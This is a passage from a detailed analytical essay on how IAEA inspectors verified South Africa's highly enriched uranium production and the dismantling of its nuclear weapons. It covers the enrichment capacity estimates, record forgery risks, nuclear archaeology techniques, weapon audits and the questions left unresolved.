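His precaution mattered because the estimate required many judgements. Hooper had to decide how well each generation of separating elements had worked, how much uranium had settled on the filters, and how long a restart should take. Reasonable people could choose somewhat different figures at every step. Even an honest estimator who knows the target may recheck the assumptions when the result misses it and stop looking for mistakes when the result fits. Since 1,000 SWU a year amounts to two significant quantities over the plant's life, a few convenient choices could have hidden a discrepancy or created one.

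The precaution guarded against Hooper's own expectations, but not against influence from the AEC. Hooper said that the team would have had no chance without the plant's workers, who had learned by experience how it behaved, and the scientists who had tried to solve its chemical problem. Senior AEC staff who knew the declared total could have coached these people to exaggerate the losses. Hooper could also have worked out roughly how much South Africa said it had made by adding up the withdrawals in the product register, and he did not explain how he had used it. His account is a recollection recorded years later, and neither his estimate nor his margin of error has been published.

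The agency's official conclusion also gives few figures. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts of HEU the plant could have produced were consistent with the initial report. Readers cannot tell whether Hooper's estimate came within 5 per cent of the declared amount or within 30. By Albright's later total, a 5 per cent error could have concealed little more than one significant quantity, and a 30 per cent error could have concealed eight.

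Later accounts have made the finding sound more definite than it was. The Nuclear Weapon Archive states that the IAEA reduced any discrepancy to less than one significant quantity, but neither of the agency's reports gives such a figure. The Belfer Center chapter attributes the agreement to the inclusion of previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 report, which compares the plant's capacity with the amounts South Africa had already declared in 1991. That declaration included the HEU from the weapons but did not say what it had been for, so the chapter may mean that only its use in weapons was previously unreported.

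Nobody can settle the matter from the IAEA's working papers on the 1993 visits. Kelley recounts that all team members had to hand in their records, which the agency locked away and did not share with any government. A search in 2004 found almost nothing. Some of the papers turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them in 2009.

### Could the AEC have forged the records?

Almost two years passed between the decision to dismantle the weapons in November 1989 and the first inspection in November 1991. If South Africa had wanted to hide HEU, AEC staff could have used that time to rewrite the most revealing logs.

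Forensic dating of sample pages, based partly on the ink, guarded against this. Perricos recalled in the PNNL conversations that the IAEA had never before checked the authenticity of a state's records in this way.

Reading the logs had already convinced Hooper that they were genuine. After a while he could recognise the habits of the individuals who had filled them in, and he did not think anyone could fake that. This was a personal impression, but it came from an unusually large sample. The plant had about 250 employees and ran three shifts a day, seven days a week. To rewrite its history, a small trusted group would have had to imitate many different people over thousands of pages, or the AEC would have had to tell many of those people about the deception.

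Comparing different kinds of record also made a partial forgery risky. Making one significant quantity of HEU would have taken about 4,500 SWU, or more than four months of the plant's work at the rate implied by Albright's figures. To hide that much by inventing a shutdown, the AEC would have had to remove four months of feed and product from the registers, reduce the electricity figures, mark stages as unavailable and invent a fault for engineers to investigate. Former operators would have had to describe the same fault when an inspector asked about it, and one overlooked maintenance note could have exposed the forgery.

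But ink dating can show only when someone wrote a figure. A false weight entered in 1983 would still have been in ten-year-old ink in 1993. Such early falsification is unlikely, since the AEC did not expect inspectors at the time and needed accurate figures to run the plant. South Africa held occasional talks about joining the NPT during the 1980s, but according to Stumpf it saw little benefit in joining without political reform at home. The government's motive to forge records was strongest later, in the period the forensic test covered.

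Small, steady understatement of production would have been much harder to detect than an invented shutdown. Operators could have hidden one significant quantity by recording slightly less product and slightly higher losses every month of the plant's life. This would have left no gap in the calendar and no unexplained fall in electricity use. The records would have been consistent with one another, and the capacity estimate would probably have been too imprecise to reveal the missing material.

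The loss figures were the best place to hide such a deception, because the inspectors had no similar plant to compare them with and depended on AEC reports to understand what had happened. Their one check that did not rely on records was to measure the lost uranium itself. Much of the uranium that had settled on filters or reacted with the equipment was in scrap and waste drums at Pelindaba.

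## Physical evidence of past production when records are weak

Inspectors could compare the logs with the scrap and waste at Pelindaba. The isotopic composition of tonnes of old uranium is harder to falsify than a figure in a register. In the early 1990s, however, scientists had only begun to work out how to reconstruct a plant's past from such material.

### What the samples could show

The IAEA did many destructive and non-destructive analyses of the pilot plant's enriched and depleted uranium. In a destructive analysis, a laboratory uses up a small sample to measure its uranium content and isotopes precisely. In a non-destructive analysis, inspectors place a detector against a container and estimate the contents from the radiation, which is quicker but less exact.

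Both methods were better at showing that the declaration was correct than that it was complete, because inspectors could sample only the containers they knew about. Even correctness was hard to test with the tails, because they were layered and a perfect measurement of one sample could still give the wrong average for its cylinder.

Inspectors also took environmental samples at Pelindaba and Vastrap. A few particles of uranium can show that someone has handled HEU nearby, but not how much. South Africa had already declared an HEU plant at Pelindaba, so inspectors would have expected to find traces of HEU there. Traces in Building 5000 would have been more suspicious, but the AEC had used the building to store radioactive waste and old equipment from elsewhere on the site, and could have blamed the traces on that. The IAEA's 1992 report includes no results from the Pelindaba samples.

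The IAEA also relied on samples to check whether the enrichment plants had used the LEU imported in 1981 as feed, and it found no evidence that they had. The AEC said it had blended some of this LEU with its own enriched uranium for Koeberg fuel and still held the rest. The IAEA did not publish which isotopes it had measured.

One likely marker of imported LEU is uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor. If the LEU contained uranium recycled from reactor fuel, enriching it would have left some uranium-236 in the HEU and tails. If the supplier had used only freshly mined uranium, there would have been no uranium-236 to find, and the IAEA would have had to rely on smaller differences. The strength of the negative result therefore depends on whether the imported LEU contained recycled uranium.

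### Reactors keep a better record

Steve Fetter's *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), published in the year of de Klerk's speech, proposed using physical evidence from reactors and enrichment plants to check what states said they had produced. Fetter expected most declarations to be honest and most records to support them. But people who knew a plant well could invent a consistent false history. For example, they could hide HEU by claiming to have made an amount of LEU that would have taken the same feed and separative work.

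Fetter's method for reactors is the simpler of the two. A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some neutrons also strike the graphite or steel of the core, where they turn traces of calcium and nickel into radioactive forms that last for a century or much longer. These parts stay in place when the fuel is replaced, so the radioactive atoms accumulate over the reactor's whole life. Inspectors can measure them at many points, calculate the total number of neutrons, and estimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made.

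Fetter expected the graphite method to be accurate to about 10 per cent. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), a study of ways to monitor reactors, gives an error of 1 to 5 per cent for the method, which needs several hundred samples. The method cannot reliably distinguish plutonium production from tritium production, because both leave the reactor core looking much the same.

Enrichment creates no new isotopes, and the machinery holds no comparable record of how much uranium it enriched over its lifetime, because most of the evidence leaves with the uranium.

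### Uranium-234 in the tails

Fetter proposed measuring the tails at enrichment plants. A tonne of tails containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could be left over from producing either 5.5 kilograms of weapons HEU or about 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. The amount of uranium-234 in the tails can indicate which was made. Natural uranium contains about 54 parts per million of this isotope, which is lighter than uranium-235 and moves even more strongly into the product. A plant making HEU has a longer chain of stages above the point where the feed enters, so its tails contain less uranium-234.

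For an ideal plant, Fetter's calculation adds a third equation to the two in the uranium-235 balance. If u is the fraction of uranium-234 in a stream and R is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, then:

F × u(F) × R(F)^(−5/3) = H × u(H) × R(H)^(−5/3) + T × u(T) × R(T)^(−5/3)

When the tails contain 0.2 per cent uranium-235, their ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is 10 to 12 per cent higher if the plant made HEU than if it made reactor fuel. The difference is smaller when more uranium-235 remains in the tails, as it did at the South African plant. The table shows the equation's results for that plant's average tails assay of 0.456 per cent.

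| Product | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) | Difference from weapons HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons HEU, 90% | 25.7 | None |
| SAFARI-1 fuel, 45% | 25.8 | 0.3% |
| Koeberg test fuel, 3.25% | 27.1 | 5% |

Modern instruments can easily measure a difference of 5 per cent, but the uranium-234 content of ore can vary by more than 10 per cent from place to place because water moves some of the atoms that decay into it. The pilot plant used imported uranium until 1979, and South Africa had more than 20 uranium mines of its own.

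Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, used computer simulations to test how much this variation matters, taking the South African plant as a model of a small, simple programme. Using one published range for natural uranium, 51 to 54 parts per million, Sharp could always distinguish the tails from enrichment to 4 per cent from those from enrichment to 93 per cent, without knowing the source of the ore. With a wider published range, 50 to 59, the test misjudged roughly a quarter of the possible cases of each kind.

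These results are too optimistic for South Africa because Sharp's examples used tails of 0.2 per cent. With tails of 0.456 per cent, the 5 per cent contrast is slightly smaller than the variation within even the narrower range of ores. Inspectors would need to find out what the feed was like, perhaps by measuring uranium-234 in HEU that the plant had made from it.

South Africa had also admitted making HEU, so the open question was how much. Sharp found that inspectors could calculate the mass of 90 per cent HEU from its tails to within 13 per cent if the feed was known and measurements were accurate to 0.1 per cent. Most of that error comes from inferring the enrichment of the HEU. Thirteen per cent of Albright's total of 677 kilograms of uranium-235 is 88 kilograms, more than three significant quantities.

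### Dating the tails

Fetter also suggested working out when tails left a plant. Enrichment leaves uranium almost free of its decay products, which then build up at a known rate. Sharp calculated that inspectors could date the average contents of a 20-year-old tank to within about a week. They would need a well-mixed sample containing both the uranium and its decay products, which Sharp warned might be difficult to get.

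Dating the tails would make it harder to hide a whole year of production. In Sharp's example, an operator who falsified a year's records and removed that year's 30 tonnes of tails would still leave a gap in the dates. If the operator claimed that the plant had made LEU instead, it would have to show several tonnes of LEU that did not exist.

An operator could avoid leaving a gap by hiding a seventh of the tails from each of seven years. Sharp argued that inspectors who knew the plant's capacity to within 10 per cent would limit this deception to about 5 kilograms of HEU a year, short of the 55 kilograms needed for a weapon. But over seven years that adds up to about 35 kilograms, which at 90 per cent enrichment contains about 31 kilograms of uranium-235, more than one significant quantity.

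### Traces in the equipment

Hiding tails would not remove the traces that uranium leaves inside a plant. In *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants*, Philippe and Glaser (2014) studied plants that enrich uranium by pushing it, as a gas, through porous membranes. Workers dismantling such plants have found large amounts of uranium particles inside. Philippe and Glaser modelled how these particles build up in the membranes over time and assessed ways of analysing them to reconstruct how a plant was operated.

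The South African plant used a different process, but it also had uranium on its filters and other equipment. The AEC recovered this uranium, which improved the uranium-235 balance but mixed deposits from different stages and years. If they had been kept separate, the deposits might have shown where and when the plant had been making HEU.

In *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence that would survive cleaning. Gaskets in enrichment plants can be made of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. Alpha particles from the uranium, most of them from uranium-234, break the plastic's long molecules to a depth of about 20 micrometres. The damaged plastic crystallises more readily, so it releases more heat when it solidifies after melting.

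Connick and colleagues used a particle beam to give PTFE the doses they expected in the pipes of a centrifuge plant. Undamaged plastic released 18.9 joules per gram. From the trend in their measurements, they calculated values of 20.5 for a plant enriching uranium to 5 per cent, 22.9 for 20 per cent and 27.3 for 90 per cent. The differences were much larger than chance would explain. The deeper, undamaged plastic in the same gasket provides a comparison and makes tampering easier to detect.

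Inspectors could not tell from a single gasket whether it had been exposed to a small amount of uranium enriched to 90 per cent or about 280 times as much enriched to 5 per cent. They would need gaskets from several points in the plant and would have to know how the plant had been laid out. The experiment used plastic irradiated in a laboratory, so it did not show how well the method would work on gaskets after years of heat, corrosion and maintenance.

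### Checking one step against the next

Heinonen describes another check, which the IAEA was developing during its work in South Africa. Uranium goes through a series of chemical conversions from ore to enriched metal, and each step has by-products and losses. The final conversion to metal, for example, leaves ash and slag. Inspectors can calculate how much slag should have come from making the declared amount of metal and compare it with the waste. They can do the same with the scrap from casting and machining.

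Heinonen calls these steps choke points because all the metal must pass through them. To hide some of it, a state would have to falsify its accounts at every step and dispose of the matching waste. But the check cannot reveal HEU that never reached the step being checked. For example, if the AEC had kept some HEU as uranium hexafluoride, there would have been no extra slag.

South Africa's waste was also hard to interpret. Some plants had served both the civilian and weapons programmes, and their wastes were mixed. Turning natural or depleted uranium into metal also leaves slag, and nobody had recorded how much of either had gone to the weapons programme. Heinonen explains the principle but gives no South African figures, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the waste matched the metal.

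### Combining measurements with doubtful records

Physical measurements can expose a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Göttsche (2024) reports in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* that the plutonium North Korea presented contained 2.4 per cent plutonium-240, while the plutonium in the waste contained about 2.25 per cent. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but could not fully reconstruct how much or when.

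Göttsche and colleagues have tried to recover more of the production history by measuring more isotopes and combining the results with the state's own records. Earlier methods for reactors mostly relied on samples from permanent structures (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024, *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*). High-level waste can still be available after a state has demolished the reactor.

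Their approach uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a judgement in the light of new evidence:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

Here x is a possible operating history and y is the measured composition of the waste. p(x) is how plausible that history seemed before the measurement, and p(y | x) is how likely that history was to produce waste of that composition. Their product gives the history's relative plausibility after the measurement. A computer repeats the calculation for thousands of histories. Inspectors can include the state's declaration in p(x) without treating it as certain.

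Göttsche describes a simulated test with two production runs at one reactor. The state had declared a run from 10 years ago but not one from 30 years ago, which had made plutonium better suited to weapons. Waste from both runs was mixed in one tank. The researchers calculated the amounts of five isotopes in the mixture and gave each an uncertainty of 5 per cent. From these amounts they recovered the age of each run, how heavily it had irradiated the fuel, and the proportions of the mixture, even without using the declaration. Adding the declared details of the recent run reduced the uncertainty about the undeclared run by roughly 30 to 50 per cent.

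The test was easier than a real investigation because the calculation assumed two runs from the start and the declared details were true. Real inspectors might not know how many runs to look for. If they start by ruling out every history that doesn't match a false declaration, no measurement can lead them to the right answer, so they have to allow a wide range of histories when they doubt the records.

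### What could still be learned in South Africa

According to VERTIC (2021), a group that studies treaty verification, South Africa provides the only practical experience of verifying how much material an enrichment programme produced outside safeguards. That would make it an obvious place to try the newer methods, but much of the evidence they need is gone.

By the time the IAEA first visited the pilot plant, the AEC had already removed the separation units from the stages that made HEU. The equipment can add little evidence of past production unless someone kept gaskets or uncleaned parts and recorded where they came from. A statistical reconstruction would also need a model of the plant's unusual process, including chemical losses that the plant's own scientists could not reproduce.

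The HEU has also become less useful as evidence. In 1992 the AEC was about to start blending some of it down to below 5 per cent enrichment. Uranium-234 in the blend comes from more than one source, so it no longer directly indicates the original feed. Unblended HEU could still indicate the feed, but chemical processing may have removed the decay products needed to date it.

The remaining evidence is the tails, if the cylinders still exist and nobody has converted their contents. An ordinary measurement of their uranium-235 would help more than any of the newer techniques. If technicians mixed each cylinder properly and measured the average assay to within 0.1 per cent of its value, the resulting error in the HEU estimate would fall from 263 kilograms of uranium-235 to about 2. The smaller errors in the earlier balance, such as those in the mass of the tails and the Koeberg fuel, would then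 dominate, at about 13 kilograms altogether, not counting uncertainty about losses and the period of depleted feed. Göttsche reports that technicians later measured various South African wastes fully, over several years, so the IAEA's unpublished accounts may already include some of this improvement.

Even a perfect assay would not reveal missing cylinders. Dating the material might, but a good assay requires melting and mixing each cylinder's contents, which would leave only an average date. The layers in a cylinder lie in the order in which the AEC added them, so inspectors would do better to sample the layers before mixing them.

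## Checking the dismantled weapons after disclosure

After de Klerk's speech, IAEA inspectors still had to account for the uranium, and also had to check how many weapons South Africa had built, whether the HEU from all of them had been returned, and whether enough of the programme was left for a later government to restart it. The team that had been checking the uranium accounts, joined by weapons experts, made three main visits in 1993. According to the IAEA, these took place from 22 April to 4 May, 3 to 11 June and 9 to 13 August.

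The agency had never verified the dismantling of a nuclear weapon. According to a CIA note written while inspectors were in the country, the inspectors had needed help from nuclear-weapon states to assess what they found in Iraq, and might need outside experts again. South Africa said, according to the same note, that it had already destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and software. But the team found some items that had not been destroyed, and these became some of its best evidence.

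### Access by invitation

The safeguards agreement gave the IAEA a right to check South Africa's HEU, but no comparable right to examine old electronics, steel parts or weapon drawings. These items are not nuclear material, and South Africa had done the weapons work before it joined the treaty. The team therefore based its objectives partly on the agreement and partly on the government's promise of full transparency.

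Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, calls these trips "transparency visits" to distinguish them from legal inspections. The team could observe and report but had no authority to make South Africa correct anything. Perricos, who led the team, recalled in the PNNL conversations that South Africa had promised in a letter to let them go anywhere and see anyone at any time. Kelley says it granted every request, including those to visit industrial and scientific organisations outside the programme.

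South Africa set two limits in advance. The team could not investigate foreign suppliers or ask about the aircraft or missiles meant to carry the weapons. The second limit was set because South Africa had only recently reached a ceasefire in Angola and did not want to reveal its conventional military capabilities.

Kelley thought both limits were reasonable and wrote that they did not prevent the team from reaching its conclusions. That is largely true of the highly enriched uranium, which came from South Africa's own plant. The limits mattered more for the history of the programme, because the team could not fully check what officials told it about outside help or military plans. No international agency inspects missiles, but South Africa separately opened its missile programme to the United States, whose personnel destroyed much of the programme's equipment.

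### Who was allowed to see the designs

Weapon records that help an inspector can also help someone build a bomb. The IAEA recruits its inspectors from more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not give them security clearances. The CIA note warned that Iran and Libya were members of the IAEA and that information from South Africa would need stricter protection than usual.

By his own account, Kelley was the only IAEA employee with full clearance from his home government for nuclear weapons information. The agency and South Africa agreed that he would conduct every interview that revealed design details. A Russian contractor with a similar clearance helped during the June visit. Colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons examined buildings, equipment and materials that did not reveal the designs, although Kelley writes that some of them pressed aggressively for design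 information.

Kelley was also forbidden to share the designs with the IAEA. He gave Blix a statement of his findings without the technical details, so Blix had to rely on a judgement that the agency could not check. The weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while the work on enrichment and uranium took hundreds.

Perricos remembered the arrangement differently. He said the South Africans did not want weapons experts to see the designs, but agreed to let him examine the records with one colleague. Since the papers were in Afrikaans, he chose a Norwegian inspector who had spent years in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The two men spent about four days in a vault, checking the records against one another.

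Both accounts may be true if Kelley handled the interviews about design while Perricos and the Norwegian compared the log books. But then two people who, by Kelley's count, had no weapons clearance read papers describing which parts went into each bomb, so the separation was probably looser in practice than Kelley's account suggests.

From 1996 to 2002, the IAEA, the United States and Russia looked for a technical solution to the same problem through the Trilateral Initiative. Engineers developed "information barriers", machines that could check a measurement without showing the secret data to the inspector. The countries never put the system into use. Kelley recommends keeping cleared inspectors from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states on standby. That would give future teams more than one expert, but other countries would still have to trust inspectors from those five states.

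### Following the HEU through two sets of books

The audit of the HEU required no knowledge of weapon design. The AEC had supplied the metal and Armscor had received it, so each transfer should have appeared in the records of both. The same was true when the metal came back. Over the whole programme, the accounts had to satisfy a simple equation:

HEU supplied = HEU returned from the weapons + scrap returned + losses + HEU kept back

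The inspectors needed to show that the last term was zero. They compared the transfer records of Armscor and the AEC, then used Armscor's dismantling records to match the HEU removed from the weapons with the entries in the AEC's accounts. The HEU metal was in storage at Pelindaba, where other inspectors had been measuring it since 1991.

The team also audited some HEU from the AEC that Armscor had processed into an alloy for SAFARI-1 fuel. This work could have hidden a diversion if someone had recorded weapons metal as reactor material or blamed a shortage on fuel production. The team concluded that this material had also gone back to the AEC.

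The two sets of books protected well against a mistake or theft within one organisation, but less well against a deception ordered by the government, which controlled both organisations and had put their senior officials on the same dismantling committee. The IAEA published no weights from the audit, so outsiders cannot see how closely the books agreed or how large the losses were.

"All" the HEU cannot have meant every gram, because casting and machining leave dust and residues. Kelley recalls that inspectors unexpectedly found traces of HEU at a firing site, which could have been evidence of an undeclared experiment. The inspectors traced them to cross-contamination in a workshop that had handled both HEU and natural uranium. Kelley does not explain how they confirmed this.

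The audit of natural and depleted uranium was much weaker, because nobody had recorded how much had gone out. The IAEA could report only that nothing suggested "substantial amounts" were missing.

### Matching the log books with the parts

To check the number of weapons, the team used log books that Armscor had kept partly to give outsiders evidence of the programme. The books recorded how workers had built each device and which numbered parts they had used. The team compared these books with Armscor's handwritten lists of what workers had removed during dismantling. It then checked the identification numbers on the surviving parts, which matched the records.

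Checking surviving parts against the records was more convincing than comparing papers alone, because a forger would have needed a log book, a dismantling list and old parts with matching numbers to invent a weapon's history. The evidence was better for the five deliverable weapons than for the demonstration device, because nobody had recorded the dismantling of that device's non-nuclear parts. The main evidence that it had been dismantled was the return of its highly enriched uranium (HEU).

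The method was less useful for finding an undeclared weapon. If officials had destroyed all the parts and papers for an extra device, the remaining records would still have matched. A gap in the part numbers might have exposed it if they ran continuously from one weapon to the next, but the IAEA did not say whether they did.

The team also visited the sites where South Africa had developed, built and stored the weapons. These included the Circle facility and its vaults, a newer Armscor laboratory nearby that was nearing completion when the programme ended, and a disused coal mine at Witbank that had temporarily held the first device. Inside an ammunition depot at Roedtan, the team saw a high-security vault built for nuclear weapons. An American expert had briefed the team beforehand on the sites known to the United States, and the team added sites of its own to South Africa's list.

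Inspectors interviewed the programme's leading staff and compared their accounts with the documents and buildings, so a false account would have had to fit the physical sites as well as the paperwork. At the Alkantpan firing range, where researchers had tested armour-piercing ammunition made with depleted uranium, the inspectors found no apparent link to the nuclear weapons.

### How the weapon count and the HEU total check each other

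South Africa declared six completed devices and the HEU for a seventh, so the inspectors expected Armscor to have returned enough metal for seven cores. If Armscor had built and kept an eighth weapon using HEU recorded in the AEC's books, it would have received more metal than it returned. If it had instead kept HEU without making it into a weapon, the log books might have looked correct, but the transfer accounts would have shown a shortage.

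Counting the weapons was not enough to account for all the HEU. According to Albright's later figures, the programme received about 93 kilograms more than the seven cores contained at the end, more than enough for another core. Inspectors therefore had to track the scrap and residues as carefully as the finished weapons.

The weapons' completion dates were a less reliable check than the total. Stumpf wrote that Armscor had finished less than one weapon a year, matching the enrichment plant's output. Kelley concluded that Armscor had completed most of the usable weapons in 1988 and 1989, after spending years correcting a serious safety fault. If Kelley is right, HEU must have accumulated well before the weapons that would use it were finished. An inspector comparing HEU production with completed weapons year by year could have mistaken this surplus for a hidden stock.

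Neither the log books nor the transfer accounts would reveal HEU that the AEC had produced secretly and never recorded. That HEU could have stayed in storage or gone into an undeclared weapon. The main check against this was the estimate of the pilot plant's capacity, so the weapons audit's findings on hidden production could be no more certain than that estimate.

### Was any of the weapons HEU unreported?

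Read literally, Heinonen's phrase "prior unreported HEUs" in the Belfer Center chapter means that South Africa left weapons HEU out of its 1991 inventory. That would have been a serious violation of its safeguards agreement.

The plant's estimated output matches the 1991 declaration. This is stronger evidence that South Africa declared this HEU than the IAEA's finding that the material was subject to safeguards when the agreement took effect, since undeclared material can also be legally subject to safeguards.

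Those two amounts could not have been close if the declaration had omitted the weapons HEU, because by Albright's figures it contained nearly two-thirds of the uranium-235 in the HEU declared in 1991. Heinonen also cites the IAEA's 1993 report as the source of his sentence, so it is not independent evidence of an omission.

Loose wording is the most likely explanation, since South Africa had not reported the metal before 1991 and did not disclose its use in weapons until 1993. Later additions to the inventory are a less likely explanation, because they came mostly from scrap, filters and other residues at the enrichment plant.

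### What counted as destroyed

The team needed a definition of destruction because South Africa still had damaged parts in storage. Under the IAEA's definition, a part counted as destroyed only if nobody could measure its critical dimensions, recognise its purpose or easily restore it. The aim was to prevent the remains from giving a new programme a head start.

The report joins these elements with "or", so it is not entirely clear whether a part had to meet all of them. The difference mattered in South Africa, where, according to Kelley, workers had cut up some steel parts so that nobody could reuse them, but the pieces could still have served as models. Such a part might be impossible to repair but still reveal its dimensions. The team showed the South Africans examples of parts that they still had to destroy completely.

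It is uncertain how much of this destruction took place before South Africa joined the treaty. Stumpf described the dismantling as essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Kelley maintains that Armscor removed the HEU but kept the weapons otherwise intact so that the programme could be restarted, and that the decision to break them up came only in 1993. The IAEA's findings fit either account because they describe the condition of the parts by March 1993 but do not date most of the work.

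According to Kelley, the independent auditor, South African physicist Wynand Mouton, mainly checked the removal and return of the highly enriched uranium (HEU) and did not oversee the destruction of the other parts or the technical papers. Kelley judged that Armscor had documented the return of the HEU carefully but had broken up the weapons haphazardly.

The team accepted other solutions for equipment that had ordinary uses. Armscor had decontaminated its machine tools for commercial work. South African officials said they had disabled the computerised test equipment by destroying its software. This measure was the hardest to verify because software is easy to copy, and the IAEA attributed the claim to South Africa.

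Perricos contrasted this approach with the one in Iraq, where inspectors destroyed the equipment. In South Africa, they arranged to track equipment to its new users and check that it remained in peaceful use. This saved useful machinery, but the IAEA had to keep checking it.

### Filling the test shafts

The two shafts at Vastrap needed a similar definition because a shaft cannot be completely removed. The IAEA and South Africa agreed that a shaft would be useless once reopening it was harder or more expensive than building a new one. Armscor prepared a plan that included the team's suggestions and began work in June 1993.

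Perricos recalled that the Air Force had the wrong coordinates for the site and flew around looking for it. Hooper, who had led the enrichment assessment, went there one Saturday to watch the work and described it in another of the PNNL conversations. Armscor had not found the local contractors it expected, so its staff had to improvise.

They planned to fill each shaft, about a metre wide, with alternating layers of sand and barrels of concrete. But a very large loader tipped in the sand faster than the air below could escape. Some of the air rushed back up, carrying sand with it, while the rest stayed trapped underneath. Adding more sand only increased the pressure. The crew lowered pipes connected to a compressor to try to blow a path through the sand and release the air, but this failed too.

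The crew also wanted film of an IAEA inspector looking into the shaft. Loose sand surrounded the opening, so they tied Hooper to the bumper of a pickup truck before he walked to the edge. The trapped air eventually leaked out, and Armscor could continue.

Safeguards inspectors watched Armscor finish sealing the shafts between 26 and 30 July. Workers filled them with sand and cast plugs of reinforced concrete at several levels, which made the shafts much harder to clear than sand alone would have. Members of the team returned on 11 August and agreed that the shafts were useless. There is better evidence for the destruction of the shafts than for that of most of the weapon parts, because inspectors saw it happen.

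### Destroying the records that proved the case

Serial numbers and log books helped to show what had happened to the weapons, but some of these papers also described how the weapons fitted together, so the team advised South Africa to destroy its archive after three months. Perricos said that anyone with these records would be "ready to do it all over again". He recalled that the team went into the desert with large trucks full of papers and burned the papers there.

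The advice protected the design information but made it impossible to repeat the investigation. Three months gave the team enough time to ask follow-up questions, but a government or historian who doubted the result years later would be too late. The IAEA's own files were not enough to recheck the result, since the agency later lost most of them.

Destroying the records also did more to prevent a second audit than to prevent proliferation. Inspectors could no longer examine the originals, but someone might have kept copies, and Perricos acknowledged that he could not guarantee otherwise. People who had worked on the weapons also remembered a good deal.

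Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is to avoid destroying evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. He mainly criticises South Africa for destroying the weapons before the IAEA arrived, which forced the team to rely on indirect evidence. His account of Libya suggests another way to handle sensitive papers. When inspectors found nuclear weapon drawings there in 2004, the head of the IAEA first wanted them destroyed, then agreed to give them to a nuclear-weapon state because they were important legal evidence.

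South Africa might have refused to give its designs to a foreign power, especially the United States, after years of sanctions. It could instead have kept the most useful records in a sealed store that neither it nor the IAEA could open alone. This would have carried a continuing risk of theft or a change of policy, but it would have let another cleared team check the number of weapons, which nobody can now do from the original archive.

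### The conclusions of September 1993

The IAEA's audit indicated that all the HEU the AEC had provided to the weapons programme had been returned and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. This finding covers only the HEU "provided by the AEC", so the team relied on its separate assessment of the enrichment plant to judge whether the AEC had declared everything it made.

The agency was more cautious about the weapons themselves. It found the records, facilities, surviving parts and estimated HEU production "consistent with the declared scope of the nuclear weapons programme", but did not claim to have proved that South Africa completed only six devices. It also found "no indication" of any remaining sensitive components that South Africa had not made useless or converted to commercial or peaceful nuclear use.

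The agency added that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. It had told its members much the same in September 1992, when it did not yet know about the Circle facility. The 1993 statement was better supported, because the team had since visited the main weapons sites and questioned the people who ran them, but it still depended on what the agency had been able to learn.

The IAEA planned to keep using South Africa's invitation to visit any place connected with the former programme, and to ask for access to other sites case by case. It said this would not replace its rights under the safeguards agreement. Those rights would remain if a later government withdrew the invitation, but they would not guarantee the same access to places without nuclear material.

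## What was never verified, and what later evidence shows

### The second enrichment plant

By September 1993 the IAEA had still not explained a gap in the uranium-235 balance of the semi-commercial enrichment plant. Inspectors had found the gap in 1992 but set it aside because this plant made only reactor fuel and the pilot plant's highly enriched uranium was more urgent.

Missing LEU could still have affected the HEU total, because the pilot plant could have enriched it further. The pilot and semi-commercial plants ran side by side for about fifteen months, from August 1988, when the semi-commercial plant reached full operation, to November 1989, when the AEC said it stopped making HEU. In that time, at 10,000 SWU a year, the pilot plant could have made about 78 kilograms of HEU enriched to 90 per cent from natural uranium, or about 190 kilograms from LEU enriched to 3.25 per cent. The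 larger amount would have required about 6 tonnes of LEU, so the inspectors needed to know whether tonnes of LEU could have left the semi-commercial plant unrecorded.

*Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, the Spanish edition of a 1995 article by three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, explains a discrepancy in the plant's uranium-235 accounts. Inspectors used the plant's operating records to model its daily operation from start-up to the September 1991 inventory. For one period, these records showed much more uranium-235 going into the store of depleted uranium than the accounting records did. Inspectors then measured samples from the store and found that the accounts contained inaccurate nominal values instead of measurements. Correcting the accounts essentially eliminated the discrepancy.

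This explanation is stronger than most of those for the pilot plant because measurements of the stored uranium supported it. But the IAEA published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was or how much of it remained. Inspectors also found some less obvious errors and omissions in South Africa's initial report. The 1991 declaration was therefore incomplete in places, although the officials did not suggest that anyone had hidden material.

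### Uranium from unnamed suppliers

The AEC never gave inspectors the shipping documents for the natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium it had imported outside safeguards. If it had imported more than it declared, it might have turned the extra into HEU that appeared in no inventory.

Undeclared natural uranium would not have helped much, because South Africa had plenty of its own and the pilot plant could enrich only a limited amount each year. Undeclared LEU would have been more useful because it was already partly enriched. The IAEA found that the AEC's records supported the AEC's account of the LEU it had imported in 1981, and that the initial report included the part that had not gone into Koeberg fuel. But only the exporter's papers could have provided an independent check.

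Neither the uranium balance nor the capacity estimate could have detected finished HEU from abroad, because both covered only what South Africa's own plant had made. There is no evidence that South Africa received any, and the programme's history counts against it. The AEC had a complete device in mid-1977 but waited more than two years for the HEU to load it, which is very unlikely if the government had a secret foreign source.

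Later evidence has identified few suppliers. Kelley lists four containers of tritium that arrived from Israel in 1977. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of some nuclear weapons. The IAEA had reported the delivery in 1993 without naming the country, and said the AEC stored the tritium until 1987 and then used it in commercial light sources. The tritium did not affect the uranium accounts, but an Israeli delivery is hard to reconcile with de Klerk's denial of any foreign collaboration. Somchem, an armaments plant near Cape Town where the AEC had done some of its earliest weapons work, would not even identify the computer codes it had obtained abroad.

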